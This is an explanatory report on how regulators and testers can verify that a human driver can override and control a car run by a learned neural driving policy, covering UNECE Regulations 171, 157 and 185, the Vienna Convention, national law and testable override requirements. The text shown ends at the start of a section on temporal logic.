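# Verifying that a human driver can override and control a car driven by a learned policy

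## Driver assistance, learned policies and vehicle approval

The simplest driver assistance systems give a warning or brake briefly. The most capable steer, brake and accelerate for most of a journey while the person behind the wheel watches the road. That person is still legally the driver and must step in when the system makes a mistake. Neural networks trained on recorded driving now do much of the steering and braking, and no engineer wrote down the rules they follow. Verifying that the driver can step in means producing evidence that the steering wheel and pedals override the network's commands and that the driver has time to use them.

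### Who has to watch the road

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from SAE International, a standards body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A single motorway drive can involve most of these levels.

A car that only warns of a vehicle in the blind spot or brakes by itself to avoid a crash is at Level 0, because the SAE taxonomy counts only features that do part of the driving on a sustained basis. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car in front, brings the car to Level 1. Using it together with lane centering, which steers continually to hold the middle of the lane, brings the car to Level 2. The driver's hands and feet may then have very little to do, but according to the SAE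 chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, the driver "must constantly supervise" and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. For example, if roadworks close the left lane ahead, a driver at Level 2 has to notice the cones, judge whether the car is responding to them, and take over if it is not.

A traffic jam chauffeur is a Level 3 feature that does all the driving in a traffic jam. The driver may stop watching the road but must stay available and drive when the feature issues a request. Until then, the system must handle obstacles such as traffic cones. A Level 4 feature never requires anyone to take over, so the system always handles them. *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes this as "system drives, you ride". In practice, Level 4 mostly means driverless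 taxis in a few cities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). A Level 5 feature would do the same on every road in all conditions, but nobody sells one.

A driving automation level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car can operate at four different levels in an afternoon. The level also describes the role the design assigns to the human, whatever the human actually does, so the label "Level 2" is not evidence that anyone is supervising. In SAE International's own example, a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver.

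UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules, sets the international rule for Level 2 systems in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which calls them driver control assistance systems (DCAS). The regulation reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5, and only an ADS may release the driver from the driving task.

### What a learned driving policy is

Engineers traditionally built self-driving software as a chain of modules, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). One module finds the lanes and the other vehicles, the next predicts where those vehicles will go, another picks a path, and the last turns the path into steering and braking. A hand-written planning module might contain a rule such as "if cones block this lane and the next lane is free for 60 metres, indicate and move over". Even if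 the rule is a bad one, a reviewer can read it, find the line responsible after a failure, and change it.

A learned driving policy replaces some or all of this chain with a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose numerical settings, called weights, are determined by training. The network takes in camera frames, usually along with the car's speed and route, and outputs either a planned path or direct commands for steering, braking and acceleration. Most training works by imitation, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the output resembles what human drivers did in recordings. ALVINN, a network that predates modern deep learning, turned road images into steering commands, and in 2016 PilotNet did so on real roads after training on human demonstrations.

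The scale has changed a good deal since then. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, notes on a 2025 talk by Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, describes the input to the company's design: seven cameras, 36 frames a second, five million pixels a frame and 30 seconds of history, cut into patches of five by five pixels. That makes about 1.5 billion patches, and the slides put the whole input at 2 billion tokens (the units a network processes). The output is two tokens, the next steering and acceleration.

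Tesla had earlier used explicit modules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Elluswamy as saying that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug", but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, most drivers will cross a solid line to get round a broken-down van if they have a clear view and nobody is coming, but writing out exactly when this is acceptable is hard. A network can learn the habit from examples, but its weights contain no readable rule about vans or cones.

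A reviewer can still examine parts of a learned driving system. Guan and colleagues point out that many current systems keep some internal structure, such as a map of the occupied space around the car. They also note that a planned path is easier to check than a bare steering command, because other software can compare the path with the road edge and obstacles before the car follows it. However, they find that failures can be harder to trace in a unified network than in a modular one, and that a network may learn shortcuts, relying on the car's own motion or the route signal while underusing the images.

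Some recent policies write out reasons in words as they drive, but it would be a mistake for now to treat those words as the missing list of rules. Going by the finding stated in the title of *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), such policies do not yet follow their written reasons, so a reviewer cannot use those reasons to predict what the car will do.

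### Why nobody can list what it will do

Roadworks are a fair example of a rare case, because studies reviewed by the Congressional Research Service found that partly automated cars had trouble with work zones, temporary markings, worn markings and snow. An engineer might describe a roadworks scene with only ten quantities, such as the distance to the first cone, the spacing of the cones, the angle at which they close the lane, the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle behind. Allowing ten values for each gives 10^10 combinations, which would take about 317 years to simulate at one run per second.

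Even that grid would leave gaps. Distance is continuous, and good behaviour at 40 and 50 metres does not by itself guarantee good behaviour at 45. Ten numbers also do not determine what the cameras record. The sun may be low, the tarmac wet, one cone on its side, or the old white line still visible beside the temporary yellow one. Each of these changes millions of the pixels that the network takes as input.

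Hand-written driving software also faces an unlimited variety of situations, but a reviewer can read its rule about traffic cones and work out how the car should respond in a whole class of them, provided the perception software detects the cones. A reviewer who has nothing but test results for a learned policy knows only how it behaved in the situations tested.

The car's own movement makes things worse. Write o_t for what the sensors record at time t, and π for the policy. The action is then a_t = π(o_t), and the next state of the scene is

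s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t, w_t)

where w_t stands for everything that other people and the weather contribute. The next images depend on s_(t+1), so they depend on what the policy has just done. Say the policy steers 20 centimetres closer to the cones than any human in the recordings. The next frame then shows the cones from a position where no recorded driver ever was. The network's output is less dependable there, a second error may follow the first, and the car moves further from anything in the training data. Guan and colleagues describe errors compounding in this way until the car leaves its route or hits something.

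As one remedy, developers added artificial disturbances to the recorded drives used to train ChauffeurNet, an earlier learned planner, so that it would also learn to recover. This helps with the kinds of disturbance they thought to add. Because a different policy will lead the car into different situations, nobody can list those situations before they have the policy.

*WOD-E2E* (2025), a collection of rare driving scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, shows how scarce data on such scenes is. An automatic search selected 6,888 miles of driving as candidates, 0.1% of the total, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03%.

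Even a very large fleet may record few or no examples of a particular rare situation. According to the notes on Elluswamy's talk, Tesla's cars can supply 500 years of driving every day, most of it boring. If Waymo's 0.03% held for Tesla as well (it may not, since the share depends on what one counts as rare), each day would bring in about 55 days of rare driving. But rare situations differ greatly, and training on overturned lorries does little to prepare a network for a flooded underpass. One particular arrangement of cones, low sun and leftover paint may appear twice in the recordings, or not at all.

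*OpenLongTail* (2026) reports similar results from simulation, in tests where a policy drove through rare scenes and its actions affected what happened next. Two versions trained with extra rare scenes had no collisions in work zones but collided in 12.5% of the tests at complex intersections, so their work-zone results did not predict how they would perform at intersections.

### Approval before sale, or certification by the maker

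Someone must still decide whether such a car may be sold, and Europe and the United States assign that decision to different parties.

In Europe, a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before cars of that type can be sold. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines type approval as the procedure by which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant requirements. The manufacturer applies, a designated testing body carries out the tests, and the authority grants or refuses a certificate. The manufacturer then declares that each car it builds matches the approved type. Member states may let only compliant vehicles onto the market. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and parts, and has approved Tesla's supervised driving system.

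European authorities also check vehicles after sale, but the minimum number of tests is small. Each member state must run at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, and no fewer than five in total. Those tests have to cover far more than driver assistance. If doubts arise, the approval authority must review the approval and can withdraw it.

The United States does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, as Owens explains in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology*, written while he was NHTSA's deputy administrator. Those standards cover a relatively small part of a vehicle. Everything else falls under a general requirement that the vehicle must not present an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA enforces this requirement by investigating possible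 defects and requiring recalls. Its investigations generally last between 4 and 18 months.

A recent case shows the order of events. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with its Cybercab, a car that has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, having told the regulator that the car met all applicable standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an inquiry the same day into the process and data behind that certification, including how far it rested on treating some standards as inapplicable. The cars were already carrying out their work while the agency began to ask why Tesla thought they complied. (A Cybercab has no driver to override anything, so the case bears on the procedure only.)

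The European procedure has the real advantage of requiring someone outside the company to examine the evidence before the public uses the car. But the approval covers every drive by every car of that type, while the evidence is a finite set of tests and documents. American manufacturers rely on the same kind of evidence, which has the same limitation. The United States also lacks an agreed method for producing that evidence, as the Congressional Research Service finds no standardised way to evaluate the safety of systems from Level 2 to Level 4.

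### The question

The evidence in such a file comes from testing, proof and audit. Testing means putting the car, or a simulation of it, through chosen situations and recording what happens. Proof means showing mathematically that a model of the system cannot behave in some unwanted way for any input in a stated set. In an audit, people outside the design team examine the manufacturer's documents, methods and reasoning, and judge whether they support the safety claim.

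UNECE requires that the driver have a means to override or deactivate the system safely "at any time". Part of this requirement may hold whatever the cameras record. If a firm pull on the steering wheel cuts out the steering motor by a route that bypasses the neural network, the override works with or without cones on the road. The rest depends on the scene, because a driver with half a second before the car reaches the cones may have no time to use a working steering wheel. "At any time" includes that half second, even in roadworks that nobody has filmed or simulated. It is unclear how anyone can show that the requirement is met when nobody can list the situations in which a driver may need to override.

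## Finding which legal duty of control applies

UNECE requires manufacturers to ensure that the driver can override the system "at any time." Traffic law separately requires the driver to keep the car under control. Only the manufacturer's duty can be checked by testing a vehicle. Who has which duty also depends on the feature in use and the country, so testers have to establish this before designing tests.

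### The Vienna Convention

Traffic law in most of Europe follows the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and its fifth paragraph adds that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". Article 13 goes further and requires drivers to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances, to be "at all times in a position to perform all manoeuvres required", and to choose a speed at which they can stop within the distance they can see. A driver who comes upon a coned-off lane too fast to stop has broken Article 13, even if cruise control set the speed.

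GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a proposal to amend the treaty because systems acting in the driver's place might conflict with the duty to be able to control the vehicle. Paragraph 5bis of Article 8, in force since 2016, addresses this by accepting a system that influences how a vehicle is driven if either the system meets the international technical rules for vehicles or the driver can override it or switch it off.

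Paragraph 5bis of the treaty makes the driver's ability to override a condition only for systems outside the international rules. A car approved under Regulation 171 satisfies the treaty by meeting that regulation, so its override requirement comes from the regulation. The treaty does not specify how hard a driver must pull on the wheel or how quickly the system must give way.

Article 34bis, which took effect in July 2022, covers automated driving. Eight governments, including France, Sweden and Russia, proposed it in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). It treats the requirement to have a driver as met while a vehicle is using an automated driving system, provided the system complies with the technical rules and with the country's own law on operating such vehicles. This applies only in the territory of the country whose rules the system meets,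 so no country has to accept automated cars because its neighbour does. The governments' memorandum also states that Article 34bis does not apply to the systems covered by paragraph 5bis, so a manufacturer of driver assistance cannot rely on it.

The boundary between the two provisions depends on the term "dynamic control". The current treaty text on Overheid.nl (2022), a Dutch government website, defines an automated driving system as one that exercises dynamic control on a sustained basis. Dynamic control means all the real-time functions needed to move the vehicle, including monitoring the road and responding to events. A car that steers, brakes and overtakes by itself performs only part of dynamic control if its design relies on a person to notice, for example, a fallen traffic cone. UNECE uses almost the same definition in Regulation 171 and adds that only the driver is in charge of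 dynamic control.

Article 34bis leaves each country to decide what a person sitting behind the wheel of an automated car must do.

### What a vehicle test can check

Suppose two identical cars approach the same roadworks with the same assistance system switched on, one with a driver who is watching the cones and the other with a driver who is asleep. Only the first driver is complying with Article 13. Police and courts normally judge afterwards whether a particular driver was in control at a particular moment. An approval authority can examine a representative vehicle, but not the people who will later buy the car.

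Verification can examine the manufacturer's side of the duty. A technician can measure the force needed to overcome the steering motor, or the delay between pressing the brake pedal and the system giving way. UNECE also separates the manufacturer's duties from the driver's in the introduction to Regulation 171, which is not intended to set requirements for drivers. Manufacturers must supply educational material, but UNECE concedes that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers will read and understand it.

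The two duties are still connected. If nobody can overpower the steering motor, even an alert driver cannot control the car, so the design itself makes compliance with Article 8 impossible. A working override removes that obstacle, but a sleeping driver will not use it. Passing an override test is therefore evidence only that a driver could have intervened.

Some of the manufacturer's duties concern the driver's behaviour. Regulation 171 requires the system to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to warn them if they are not. This is still a requirement on the vehicle, and a test driver can check it by looking away.

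### Assistance under Regulation 171

Regulation 171 covers passenger and goods vehicles with systems that provide sustained help with both steering and speed. However, if a car's automatic steering function is approved under Regulation 79, the older regulation on steering equipment, Regulation 171 applies to that function only if the manufacturer declares it to be part of a DCAS. This is true even when another system controls the speed at the same time. Two Level 2 cars may therefore have to meet override requirements from different regulations.

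Under Regulation 171, the driver always remains responsible, even when the system initiates an overtaking manoeuvre. The manufacturer must design the system to follow national traffic rules in any manoeuvre it initiates. When the driver initiates a manoeuvre, the system only assists and need not ensure that the manoeuvre is legal. UNECE admits that full compliance may not be possible, because traffic rules are complex and differ between countries, and it relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. The driver is therefore expected to catch some of the system's legal mistakes as well as its dangerous ones.

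The requirements also depend on the version of the regulation. The original text entered into force on 22 September 2024, and UNECE has since drawn up two numbered series of amendments. A reader can identify the version from the first two digits of the approval number on the certificate, which are 00 for the original text.

The 01 series allows systems on highways to withhold hands-on requests, which are prompts to put one's hands back on the wheel. Regulation 171 defines a highway as a road that prohibits pedestrians and cyclists and physically separates the two directions of traffic. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the 02 series also covers manoeuvres that the system initiates on roads other than highways or while withholding hands-on requests. It adds stricter driver monitoring and makes clear that a DCAS may operate only when a driver is in control.

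UNECE's working party on automated and connected vehicles (GRVA) sent the 02 series for a vote in June 2026. Amendments then have a six-month objection period, as a United Nations (2025) notice on earlier changes to Regulation 171 shows, so the 02 series could not take effect before late December 2026. The two older versions remain in use and continue to change. GRVA sent supplements to both for a vote in November.

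None of these versions has a separate category for learned driving policies. UNECE describes the regulation as technologically neutral, so replacing hand-written steering code with a neural network does not change the duties.

### Automated driving under Regulations 157 and 185

Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for motorways and similar roads. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

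Nobody has to supervise a Level 3 feature while it drives, so Regulation 157 sets requirements for the driving itself. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives two examples. One clause specifies the following distance, which a tester can check in many situations. Another requires the system to aim for stable motion within its lane so that it doesn't confuse other road users, but sets no strict measure of success. The system itself must keep its lane under Regulation 157, whereas under Regulation 171 the driver must correct a car that wanders in its lane.

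On 24 June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved broader rules for automated driving systems in general, in vehicles from light four-wheeled ones to buses and lorries. The rules come in two parallel texts, each under a different international agreement. One is to become Regulation 185, for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries that will write the rules into their own law, including the United States, Canada and China.

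Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the new rules to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, still calls the text a draft and prints the number in square brackets. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the agreement object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that the agreement has 62 parties and that those voting in June were unanimous, so the 13 objections needed to stop the regulation seem unlikely.

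The new rules distinguish two kinds of feature, as the security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user, a person who must resume control when the system requests it. The system must verify that this person is ready before handing over control, and if nobody responds, it must bring the vehicle to a safe and controlled state. An ADSF-2 feature works without a fallback user, although people in the car may know how to drive.

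These rules differ most from those for assistance in how they treat deactivation. Under Regulation 171 the driver may intervene at any time, without the system first assessing whether the driver is fit to do so. With an automated system, there may be good reason to refuse. If a passenger wakes up in a car that has been driving itself at 110 km/h and immediately presses the button for manual control, handing over at once could be the most dangerous response available.

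In change requests listed on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, warn that the present wording could be misread as requiring the system to begin deactivating whenever the user asks. For ADSF-2 features, they want the deactivation procedure to start only if the system finds the user available to drive. The system would then give up control gradually as the user takes over, and could increase its control again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. If the user was still not suitably engaged when the available time ran out, the system would end the procedure.

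The meaning of "suitably engaged" is in dispute. The same group wants the user to be physically in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the transition. A new working group begins the second phase of work on the regulation in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its drafts are due by January 2029. Until then, testers must work with the current wording. They should not reuse the Regulation 171 test unchanged, because a system that yields instantly to any input would pass a test for assistance but might be unsafe as an automated system.

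Other parts are unfinished too. The United Kingdom has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them. Japan has proposed a review of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision, because their decisions are hard to inspect and their behaviour is hard to reproduce. The official guidance on interpreting the regulation is due for a vote in March 2027, weeks after the regulation is expected to take effect.

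### The dispute over where assistance ends

When GRVA discussed the 02 series of Regulation 171 in January 2026, Norway welcomed the stricter driver monitoring but had reservations about the additions for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres, which it said "may make DCAS too close to ADS". The session report reproduced with GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) contains no direct reply.

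China's representative asked a related question, whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar point. The chair of the drafting group replied that each phase had added new uses to the regulation and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in earlier ones. This reply explains why the amendments are so frequent, but it gives no evidence of safety and does not address the closeness to automation. GRVA's chair said that the regulation was expected to improve safety and that data from all delegations would be welcome. GRVA then adopted the draft.

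The text of Regulation 171 offers a better reply to Norway than the drafters gave. A DCAS assists a driver, who remains responsible even when the car overtakes. The law is clear enough on this point, but Norway's concern makes most sense as one about how drivers behave, and UNECE's own introduction supports it. Drivers trust a system more as it performs better, and they may then supervise it less or even mistake it for full automation. UNECE also acknowledges that driver monitoring looks for physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged.

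ETSC makes a similar argument in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, objects that the driver remains "100% legally responsible" while being asked to monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. ETSC and UNECE largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether eye tracking and warnings are enough to address it. Resolving that disagreement requires experiments rather than definitions.

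The same argument came up again in May over "highway-like roads". The carmakers' association OICA proposed defining these as divided roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h and no level junctions, but open to cyclists and pedestrians. A draft supplement would have allowed 01-series systems not to issue hands-on requests on such roads at speeds up to 130 km/h. France's expert noted that the concept was intended for the 02 series only, and Norway's asked what safety benefit it would bring.

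The legal category stays the same when the driver takes their hands off the wheel. The driver must still do everything Articles 8 and 13 require, but with less physical contact to help, so the manufacturer needs stronger evidence that an ordinary driver can still step in.

### National law

Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act sets out the in-between role. It allows the driver of a car with a highly or fully automated driving function to turn away from the traffic and the controls, but the driver must stay alert enough to take over. They must do so without delay when the system requests it, or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the function no longer hold. A driver who ignores a burst tyre because no request appeared has therefore broken the law. Section 1a requires the vehicle to let the driver manually override or deactivate the function at any time. German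 rules use "technical equipment" for what EU regulations call an automated driving system (*Automated vehicles*, 2026), so a search for the EU term may miss the relevant German provision.

In the United Kingdom, the government accepts that it must comply with the Vienna Convention, and drivers must for now keep proper control of their vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a new role, the "user-in-charge", for someone who is in a position to control the car while an authorised feature drives it. That person will generally be immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, until the time for responding to a request to take over has ended. However, after the June vote, the law firm Shoosmiths reported in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* that the government still had to produce secondary legislation and guidance, so it is not safe to plan a test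 on the assumption that a British driver already has this immunity.

The United States is not a party to the 1968 treaty, but it is a party to an earlier one, from 1949, which also requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. State law sets the driver's duties, while the federal government regulates the vehicle, and no federal safety standard is specific to Level 2 systems. The new global rules will not change this automatically. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin a process of incorporating the global regulation, but may give notice that it cannot. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and comments are open until 31 July 2027.

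China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the fallback user of a Level 3 system fails to take over, the system must carry out a risk-reducing manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so. China told GRVA in January that it was also developing a national standard corresponding to Regulation 171.

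### From the feature to the duty

Which row of the table applies depends on the feature in use and what the person is meant to do while using it, not on the product name or the position of the driver's hands. A feature designed to rely on a person to notice hazards is assistance, but if the person only has to respond to a request, they are a fallback user. A car may move between rows during a journey, and each feature then needs its own tests.

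The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, leave out driver availability monitoring because a feature that needs no fallback user has no driver to monitor.

| What the feature does | Duty on the person | Duty on the manufacturer | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers under a Regulation 79 approval, with or without cruise control, and is not declared part of a DCAS | Supervise and control the car throughout | Meet the steering rules, including those on override | Regulation 79 |
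| Steers and controls speed as a DCAS, with hands on the wheel | Supervise and control the car throughout | Let the driver intervene at any time, and monitor the driver's engagement | Regulation 171, in the version shown by the approval number |
| Does the same with hands off, or initiates manoeuvres itself | The same, with no reduction | The same, plus the conditions for these features | Regulation 171, 01 or 02 series; check that the series is in force |
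| Keeps its lane on a motorway and needs no supervision | Stay available and take over on request; national law may add more | Drive safely, request a takeover and cope if nobody responds | Regulation 157, then national law |
| Drives within other stated conditions and needs a fallback user | Stay available and take over on request; national law may add more | Check that the user is ready, and reach a safe state if not | Regulation 185 (ADSF-1) once in force, then national law |
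| Drives within stated conditions and needs no fallback user | No duty to drive while the feature is active, where national law permits this | Handle every situation within those conditions, and control any handover | Regulation 185 (ADSF-2) once in force, EU rules for fully automated vehicles, then national law |
| Any of these in the United States or China | Set by state law in the United States and by national and local rules in China | Federal standards and defect law in the United States; GB 44721:2026 for Levels 3 and 4 in China | The law of the place of use |

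## Rewriting the duty as requirements that can be tested

A manufacturer of a driver control assistance system must let the driver intervene at any time, but no instrument measures whether a driver is "in control". Testers need statements that a recording can show to be true or false, and splitting control into three properties gets them closer. Authority means that the driver's input overrides the network's, so if the driver turns the wheel left while the network commands right, the car goes left. Controllability means that the driver has the time and means to correct what the network does. Engagement means that the driver is paying attention.

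A car with a flawless override may still swerve towards the cones too fast for anyone to use it. A gentle car that yields to a light touch is no help if the driver is reading messages. The probability that a driver corrects an error is therefore a product:

P(correction) = P(attentive) × P(enough time | attentive) × P(override works | attentive, enough time)

With invented figures of 95%, 90% and 100%, the product is 85.5%, so about one error in seven would go uncorrected even if the car's override never failed.

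### What each property depends on

Authority can be shown without knowing anything about the policy, provided the override lies outside the network. Let d be the driver's input, p the network's command and M the component that combines them. The steering motor then receives

u = M(d, p)

Authority holds if u follows d for every possible value of p whenever d is above the override threshold. A steering command is a number between two limits, so a reviewer can check M over the whole range. The reviewer does not need to examine images of roads, including roadworks, because the scene can affect M only through p.

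This argument fails if the network can reach M by another route. For example, if a designer uses a network to judge whether a movement of the wheel was deliberate, then d also depends on a network, and the reviewer must again consider which scenes might confuse it.

Controllability depends on the worst command the policy can give. If a car passes the cones with half a metre to spare and then swerves towards them with sideways acceleration *a*, in m/s², it reaches them after √(2 × 0.5 / *a*) seconds. At 1 m/s² the driver has one second. At 3 m/s², the most that UNECE lets a manufacturer specify for ordinary lane keeping in a passenger car, the driver has 0.58 seconds. The driver has no more time in a sharp swerve, however many gentle passes the car has made before. A tester therefore needs a limit on the worst command, either from analysis of the network or from a separate component that caps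 the steering.

Engagement varies between drivers and from one hour to the next. A tester can check with a stopwatch whether a warning arrives on time, but can only estimate how often drivers watch the road, from a sample and with a margin of error. Regulation 171 can obscure this difference because UNECE defines driver disengagement as "the system's determination" that the driver is currently unable to drive safely and intervene. An inattentive driver whom the system misses is therefore not "disengaged". Passing the monitoring requirements is evidence about how the monitor performs, and only indirect evidence about whether drivers pay attention.

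### A driver who overrides wrongly

Suppose the car pulls out to pass a parked van, and the gap in oncoming traffic is long enough. The driver thinks the gap is too short, grabs the wheel, brakes, and stops beside the van in the oncoming lane. The driver was attentive and the override worked, but the outcome is worse than if the driver had done nothing.

Regulation 171 does not allow the system to refuse a bad override, since a steering input by the driver overrides the steering assistance, with no exception for mistaken inputs. Paragraph 5.1.4 requires a means to "safely override" the system. The more natural reading of "safely" is that the act of overriding must not itself create a danger, for instance by making the car lurch when the steering motor stops applying force. If it meant that the result must be safe, the system would have to assess the driver's decision before carrying it out,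 which contradicts the steering clause.

A mistaken override belongs under controllability. UNECE's definition covers hazardous conditions caused by either the driver or the system, so a tester can check whether harm is still avoidable after the override. The driver may recover, or automatic emergency braking may help, since an active DCAS must not suppress it. I do not see a need for a fourth property, though controllability must now cover some hazards that the network did not create.

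Deciding which overrides are wrong is also harder than it looks. *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles* (Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka, 2022) used a simulator to study what happened when drivers interrupted the system's emergency manoeuvre. When no vehicles were adjacent, interrupting it reduced the risk of collision. A driver may thus be right to override the system even in an emergency, and a tester should not score an override as an error merely because it differs from the system's planned manoeuvre.

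A driver can override the steering by accident, for example by knocking the wheel with a knee. A UN clause on automated steering, reproduced in Law Insider's *System override*, requires the manufacturer to set the threshold high enough "to prevent unintentional override" and to justify it. Regulation 171 limits the force needed for steering override to 50 N but sets no minimum, so a car that dropped its steering assistance when a sleeve brushed the wheel would meet the limit. The tester therefore has to examine accidental override separately, as a matter of controllability.

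### "Shall", "shall aim to" and "shall be designed to"

UNECE words its requirements in three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

"The system shall" marks a requirement that the car should always meet, including in all relevant tests. The steering limit is one such requirement, so the car fails if a tester needs 60 N to override the steering in even one properly measured run. The regulation allows a failed run in some driving tests, such as stopping for a stationary vehicle. The authority runs the basic version twice, and if one run fails, the car can still pass by succeeding in a third. Override is not among those tests, so there is no reason to allow a failed run when testing it.

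"Shall aim to" marks a requirement that the system should generally meet, though circumstances may prevent it. For example, a system that detects a risk of collision must aim to avoid the collision or make it less severe. One crash into a cone does not prove a breach, but the regulation does not specify what failure rate would. Unless the tester sets a rate before the first run and requires an explanation for each failure, almost any result will be consistent with the requirement.

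UNECE uses the phrase "shall be designed to" for requirements that are difficult to verify from performance and easier to verify from the design, for example by examining the control strategy. The phrase suits the central duties on controllability and engagement, where UNECE uses it, because no set of test drives can include every dangerous command or every kind of driver. But a learned policy has no written control strategy to examine, so the evidence has to come from parts whose design a reviewer can read, such as a cap on steering output, together with tests designed to defeat them.

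The wording was negotiated. GlobalAutoRegs' list of drafting papers for 2023 includes a July proposal to resolve the use of the three phrases and an August British comparison of "aim to" and "designed to". In an earlier dispute over steering rules, the draft required that a system "shall be designed so that" excessive steering intervention was suppressed, and the carmakers' association OICA asked for objective thresholds instead, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). A numerical threshold is easier to test, and it lets a manufacturer know in advance what it has to achieve.

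### The override clauses

Paragraph 5.1.4 of Regulation 171 requires a means to override or deactivate the system at any time. Separate paragraphs require both, so an off switch alone is not enough. Paragraph 5.5.3.4, which covers override in detail, allows the system to stay active while the driver intervenes, provided that the driver's input has priority.

| Driver's action | What gives way | When assistance returns |
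|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system is braking | Speed control | Only after a separate action by the driver |
| Uses any brake to hold the car at a standstill | Speed control | Not stated |
| Accelerates harder than the system is accelerating | Speed control | The system resumes, on the basis of the current maximum speed |
| Turns the steering wheel, with a force that need not exceed 50 N | Steering assistance | Not stated |

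The brake and accelerator clauses compare the driver's input with what the system is already doing. If the system is slowing the car at 3 m/s² and the driver presses the brake pedal only hard enough for 2 m/s², the brake clause does not apply. A tester who checks the brake override while the system is braking hard may therefore wrongly record a failure.

The two pedals also differ in what happens after the driver releases them. If the driver brakes for the cones and then lifts their foot, the car does not speed up again by itself. If the driver accelerates to 110 km/h when the current maximum is 100 km/h and then releases the pedal, the system resumes control of the speed. If pressing the accelerator takes the car above the national speed limit, the system may no longer assist. In that case the manufacturer must keep the change controllable, for example by not cutting the steering while the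 driver's hands are off the wheel.

UNECE includes the transmission among the controls a driver can use to override, but paragraph 5.5.3.4 has no clause on the transmission, so a tester who shifts the car into neutral can apply only the general rule about priority.

The regulation also does not prescribe an override test. The authority assesses override by auditing the manufacturer's documents and running a scenario agreed for the purpose, and must take the pass and fail criteria from the technical requirements and the manufacturer's declarations. The steering clause gives a force but no response time. If a car takes two seconds to yield to the driver's steering, the authority therefore cannot cite a time limit that the car has missed, and has to argue from the words "priority", "safely" and "at any time".

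Later amendments may change the clauses, so testers need the text that matches the approval number. The first supplement to the original text took effect on 12 June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the United Nations made the 01 series binding from 26 September 2025. The committee responsible adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Based on GlobalAutoRegs' list of amended paragraphs, the supplement to the original text that went forward for a vote in November does not change 5.5.3.4.

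An amended wording in circulation by August 2025 keeps the 50 N limit and still gives no response time. It relaxes the braking clause by letting speed control return without a separate action if the driver's braking reduced speed by no more than 30 km/h within two seconds. A brake test written for the original text could therefore fail a car that complies with the amended one. The amended wording also lets the driver end a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, by steering against it.

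### The steering clause in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must hold over time. To translate the steering clause into it, the tester must specify everything the wording leaves open. A computer can then check a recording against the resulting formula.

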